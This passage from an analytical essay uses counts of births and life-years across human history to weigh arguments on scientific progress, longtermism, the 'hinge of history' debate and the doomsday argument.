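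The more important disagreement was about how modern scientists spend their time. Said thought that grant applications and departmental politics took up much of it, and that the funding system kept many researchers busy with artificial problems. Someone replied that eighteenth-century gentleman scholars had estates to run, and that most scientific thought might still be happening now even if a modern professor did 90% less science than one of them. Said accepted that the total time spent on science was far greater today, but denied that this showed how much thought went into it.

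Conceding the 90% figure is too generous. If each living scientist did a tenth as much as each dead one, the living 90% would have contributed slightly less than the dead 10%. The living account for about 75% of working years, so by that measure their share of science stays above half only if a year of modern work produces more than a third as much science as a year of earlier work. A decline that large is not absurd, but Said offered no measurement of one.

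Ray's original sentence about "scientific thought" should be amended to match her final position, which was narrower and easier to defend. She wrote that she had wanted to describe how much time people had spent trying to do science, and that she was much less certain how much science got done.

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen introduced the PhD statistic with the words "no wonder the rate of productivity growth has been so high". Cowen, who had written a book called *The Great Stagnation*, was being ironic. His point was that a huge increase in researchers had not brought a matching increase in growth.

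Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), published on his blog Slate Star Codex a month after Ray's essay, gives several possible explanations for this. As a field grows, it may mostly gain competent careerists, while the few inspired people remain as few as before. Universities may have become worse at getting research out of researchers. Or earlier scientists may have already made the easy discoveries. LessWrong readers argued about this last idea. One noted that students now learn at school what Newton and Gauss had to work out, and according to another comment, inventing calculus is perhaps a thousand times harder than learning it from a polished textbook.

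Gastfriend agrees that discoveries are getting harder but thinks that each small advance now helps far more people, because scientists everywhere can build on it. He also argues that falling standards can't cancel the growth in research. Even if the share of reproducible findings had halved during the twentieth century, that would undo only one of about seven doublings in the number of papers. His argument shows that the amount of sound research has grown enormously, but Cowen's complaint is about research's effect on the economy, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

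### Evolution

Ray names evolution as one subject for which the funnel is a bad guide. Evolution is cumulative and works through generations, regardless of how many people each one contains. If a generation lasts about 27 years, humans have had roughly 1,900 generations since 50,000 BC and only 26 since 1309. Half of all life-years were therefore lived during just over 1% of the generations.

She allows one exception, that any particular mutation is more likely to occur when there are more people. New mutations arrive with new people, so births matter here rather than life-years. In the PRB table that Fabiano and Clare reproduce, more than a quarter of all births fall after 1309, so recent centuries have produced far more than their share of new mutations. But these mutations have had very little time to spread. One that first appeared in 1900 has been through only four or five generations.

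## What the numbers mean for longtermist and anthropic arguments

Ray makes neither longtermist nor anthropic arguments, but other people use numbers like hers to make both. The blog reader who felt less lucky to be alive now was making a small anthropic argument. By PRB's population figures, the years from 1950 to 2018 make up 0.13% of the time since 50,000 BC but 17% of the life-years. Landing in those years would be very surprising if your life were a random draw from calendar time, but unremarkable if it were drawn from the life-years lived so far.

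### How likely is something momentous in our lifetime?

Two American bloggers disagreed in 2024 about which of these ways of counting to use. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer objected to the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others who expect AI to transform the world soon. He assumed that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and will last another 50,000. A 100-year life covers 0.033% of that time (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33%). He thought it very unlikely that so short a span would contain the most important period in history, and argued that anyone who believes it does needs extraordinary evidence, because people naturally overrate their own time.

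Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that this calculation works only for events that are equally likely in any year. Other events depend on how many people are alive, or on how fast technology and the economy are advancing. His estimates of how much of each falls within a modern lifetime are very different:

| What the event depends on | Example | Share in a modern lifetime |
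|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| Number of people | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technological and economic progress | The most important invention | about 15–20% |

The funnel is relevant to events that depend on the number of people. Alexander's 7% is the share of all people ever born who are alive now, which rises to about 13% if only 66 billion people have ever been born. Life-years are arguably a better measure for playwrights, since a child who died at age one never had the chance to write anything. By PRB's figures, the century to 2018 contained about 21% of all life-years.

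Alexander measured progress by the size of the world economy, which has grown from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's life, so two-thirds of all the growth happened in that time. But early advances such as farming multiplied a very small economy, so Alexander preferred to compare percentage growth using logarithms, which put 20% of the growth in deBoer's lifetime. A similar calculation with productivity gave 15%.

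The 20% figure depends heavily on the starting point, which Alexander doesn't state. A figure of 20% implies that the economy began at about $500 billion. If the count starts in 8000 BC with 5 million people, each producing perhaps $1,000 a year, the share falls to 11%. Alexander also estimated a 30% chance of living through a change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. He doubled his 15% because there have been two such changes, but two is few cases from which to estimate a rate.

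DeBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answered that progress has slowed greatly since about 1970. He argued that an American from 1910 would find the homes, roads and medicine of 1960 transformed, while someone from 1960 would find much of 2010 familiar. He added that, by Alexander's logic, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason to think they lived in extraordinary times.

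Earlier people did think they lived in important times, and many of them were right. If the century from 1870 to 1970 changed human life more than any other, as deBoer believes, then the most important century so far ended within living memory. His own calendar argument implies that this was extremely unlikely. His low opinion of AI, based on the systems of 2024, has also held up poorly. But his warning about bias doesn't depend on either point, and Alexander's arithmetic doesn't address it.

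DeBoer and Alexander also counted over different periods. DeBoer's 300,000 years include 50,000 still to come, while Alexander's 7% covers only people born so far. If 8.3 billion people were alive throughout those 50,000 years, they would live 415 trillion life-years, and a century at today's population would be 0.2% of all life-years, past and future. That is only six times deBoer's corrected figure, whereas counting the past alone, the last century's share of life-years is about 500 times its share of calendar time. Alexander recognised the problem. He wrote that if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime, but that this is not the chance that it will end in ours.

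### The hinge of history

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, made the size of the future central to the question. The title comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill calls a time influential if someone can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources directly, rather than investing them. At a 5% return, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so an altruist who expects a more influential time to come has a reason to save for it.

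MacAskill begins with the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles other solar systems and a trillion trillion people follow, the chance is one in a million trillion. These figures are priors, the probabilities to start from before looking at specific evidence. To raise the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to favour the claim that you are among them by a factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and MacAskill thinks the informal arguments that we live at the hinge of history deserve little more weight than that.

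He does take one of those arguments seriously. Economic growth is unusually fast and can't continue for long. Even at 2% a year, the economy after 10,000 years would produce 10 billion billion times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. A period of rapid change is a likely time to encounter a decisive technology. But the same reasoning would also apply to the next few centuries, so it gives no clear reason to spend now instead of later.

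Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had stated the claim in a way that assumed humanity would survive. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we already knew that trillions of people would follow us, reducing the risk of extinction would not be urgent.

Mogensen therefore allows for both short and long futures, which greatly changes the prior. If N is the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N across the possible futures. This can be much larger than 1 divided by the average N, because a modest chance of a short future can account for most of the average of 1/N while hardly affecting the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1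 ÷ 7,700, so the prior is at least 1 in 77,000.

The correction is sound, and it removes MacAskill's reason for treating Parfit's original claim as almost impossible. But it doesn't make it plausible that we are both exceptionally influential and have a vast future ahead. Most of the probability it adds comes from futures in which nobody follows us, so there are few people to compare us with.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in a comment on MacAskill's earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Ord argued that a decisive event is more likely to come early, because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values would prevent any later one. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives something that has not happened in n periods a 1 in (n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so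 the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002.

Ord then proposed measuring history in people or person-years. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone ever born is alive now, so the chance of a decisive event this century becomes about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with a variant of the rule that he preferred. Another commenter linked to Ray's essay and used her estimate of the share of human experience lived by people alive today to get "something like 1/7 - 1/14". Within Ord's model, the funnel can therefore make such an event more than a hundred times as likely.

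MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people or person-years, but he did not agree that the odds should fall over time as Ord proposed. He later objected that Ord's prior depends too much on who is counted, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past. Ord had already conceded part of this in the discussion. When time is measured in centuries, his rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event would not already have happened.

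### A crowded present and a vast future

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* opens by asking the reader to imagine living every human life in turn, from the first person to the youngest alive today. In the New York Times version, this takes about 100 billion lives and four trillion years. The total is probably too high, but the thought experiment helps the reader picture what a life-year count measures.

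MacAskill then adds the lives still to come. According to Prospect's review of the book (2022), 99.5% of this combined life could be ahead even if humanity lasts only as long as the average mammalian species. MacAskill assumes a population one-tenth of today's for this figure, and on that scale he compares the reader to a five-month-old baby. Replacing his four trillion past years with 1.7 trillion makes the baby about two months old and changes 99.5% to 99.8%, so the dispute over the past total barely affects his argument.

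Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) shows a larger population over the same sort of period. It assumes that humanity survives for another 800,000 years, that the population settles at 11 billion, and that people live to 88 on average:

800,000 ÷ 88 × 11 billion = 100 trillion births

In that future, everyone alive today would make up less than 0.01% of all people ever born, even though the present is crowded compared with the past. Future generations would live 8,800 trillion life-years, and the 1.7 trillion lived so far would equal about 0.02% of that. The midpoint of human experience would move from the Middle Ages to around 400,000 years from now.

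Our World in Data describes the scenario as an illustration, not a prediction. With a steady population of 1 billion, the scenario would produce 9.1 trillion births. If humanity lasted for the billion or so years that Earth may remain habitable, the original assumptions would give 125 quadrillion births.

The shape of the funnel doesn't imply any of these futures, because the same past could also be followed by a shrinking population. About 140 million babies are born each year, or 4.2 billion in a thirty-year generation. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the one before, all later generations together would have only three times as many births, or about 13 billion.

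Estimates of how long humanity will last need other evidence, such as extinction rates. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* draws on work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the age of our species to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They estimated that it is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, which implies at least another 87,000 years on average if nature is the only danger. Their method uses calendar time, which is appropriate for asteroids and supervolcanoes. It can't measure the risk from nuclear weapons or other recent inventions, because people have survived them for less than a century.

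### The doomsday argument

Some philosophers and physicists think the number of people who have lived so far is evidence about how many will follow. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised this argument in the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it, most fully in *The End of the World* (1996). The usual illustration has two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball from one of them, without knowing which, and it is number 7. This is strong evidence that you chose the urn with ten balls.

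Leslie treats your place in the order of human births in the same way. Suppose you give a 1% chance to only 200 billion people ever being born and a 99% chance to 100 trillion. If you are a random pick from all of them, any particular birth rank within the first 200 billion is 500 times as likely under the smaller total. Multiplying the odds by 500 raises the chance of the smaller total from 1% to 83%. The result is the same whether your rank is about 66 billion or 117 billion, since both are possible under either total.

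Population growth makes this conclusion less strange than it sounds. If births doubled in every generation until humanity died out, about half of everyone ever born would belong to the last generation. Real growth has been slower and less regular, but people alive today make up 7% to 13% of everyone born so far. If humanity ended soon, living near the population's peak would be ordinary, but if the population instead stayed level for 800,000 years, only about one person in a thousand would have lived this early.

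But a peak need not end in disaster. In the example of shrinking generations, most people would also live fairly near the peak. The doomsday argument favours a small total number of people, whatever the cause.

In *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott offered a version that needs no initial guess about the total. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Assuming that he had arrived at a random point in its existence, he calculated a 50% chance that it would last another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

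Applied to humanity, the rule is:

chance that the future is more than k times as large as the past = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

When k is 39, the chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. There is also a 2.5% chance that the future is less than a thirty-ninth of the past, which leaves 95% in between. The upper limits depend on what is counted:

| What is counted | Total so far | Upper limit on the future | Time to reach it at present rates |
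|---|---|---|---|
| Births, lower estimate | 66 billion | 2.6 trillion | 18,000 years |
| Births, PRB estimate | 117 billion | 4.6 trillion | 33,000 years |
| Life-years | 1.7 trillion | 66 trillion | 8,000 years |
| Calendar years | 300,000 | 11.7 million | 11.7 million years |

These times assume 140 million births and 8.3 billion life-years each year. The limit comes sooner in life-years than in births because people now live much longer. The world adds about 59 life-years for every birth, compared with a past average of 15 to 26. The same rule gives an even chance that the future will be no larger than the past. At present rates, the future would equal the past in about 200 years if measured in life-years, or in 470 or 840 years if measured in births.

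The 100 trillion births in the Our World in Data scenario are far beyond either limit. Under Gott's rule, a future at least that large has a chance of about 1 in 1,500, using the lower birth estimate. This doesn't defeat longtermism, because a future ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount to the expected number of future people. Ord pointed out that the expected number is infinite if the population has no upper limit, though he wasn't sure what to make of that.

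### Can the argument be right?

Gott's rule holds up better than one might expect against a common first objection, that someone in the distant past could have reasoned the same way and been wrong. About 2.9 billion people had been born by 10,000 BC, according to Random Lives, so the rule's upper limit at that date would have been another 113 billion births. Only about 63 billion have followed. The rule has to fail for some people because some have to be early, and so far it has failed only for the first fortieth of humanity.

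A more serious objection is that we know much more about our situation than our position in the order of human births. Alexander notes that the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure. Direct evidence about pandemics, weapons or falling birth rates should likewise count for more than Gott's rule. Leslie's version can take such evidence into account, because it starts from the probabilities the evidence supports and then shifts them towards a smaller total number of humans.

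The self-indication assumption would cancel that shift. On this view, your existence is evidence that many people exist, because a larger population gives you more chances to exist. In the example above, a total of 100 trillion is 500 times as large as 200 billion, so your existence multiplies the odds of the larger total by 500. Your early birth rank then divides them by 500, and the chance of the smaller total goes back to 1%. MacAskill accepts the assumption and agrees that it neutralises the doomsday argument, but points out that it does not settle whether we are unusually influential.

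The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the assumption in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) because of a case he calls the presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under the assumption, a philosopher could tell them not to bother because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely, but few people would accept that advice.

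But the self-sampling assumption also has strange results when used without the self-indication assumption. In another of Bostrom's cases, Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. Under the self-sampling assumption, being the first two of billions would be so unlikely that they can be almost certain Eve won't conceive, whatever they do. Accepting and rejecting the self-indication assumption therefore both lead to results that seem absurd, and philosophers have not agreed on which to accept.

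Anthropic arguments also depend on the reference class, the set from which you treat yourself as a random draw. It might include Neanderthals, or exclude infants, who can't wonder about their birth rank. Bostrom considers a version in which the draw is from moments of experience instead of people. Life-years are the natural unit for that version, so a person who lives to 80 counts 80 times as much as a baby who dies at one.

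Leslie accepted that the reference class is open to choice, but replied that a narrower class gives a narrower forecast. If the class contains only people much like us, the forecast is that there will be few more people like us, and very different descendants might still flourish. Bostrom went further, arguing that people at different times may reasonably use different reference classes, and that logic does not require us to choose one that makes an early end more likely.
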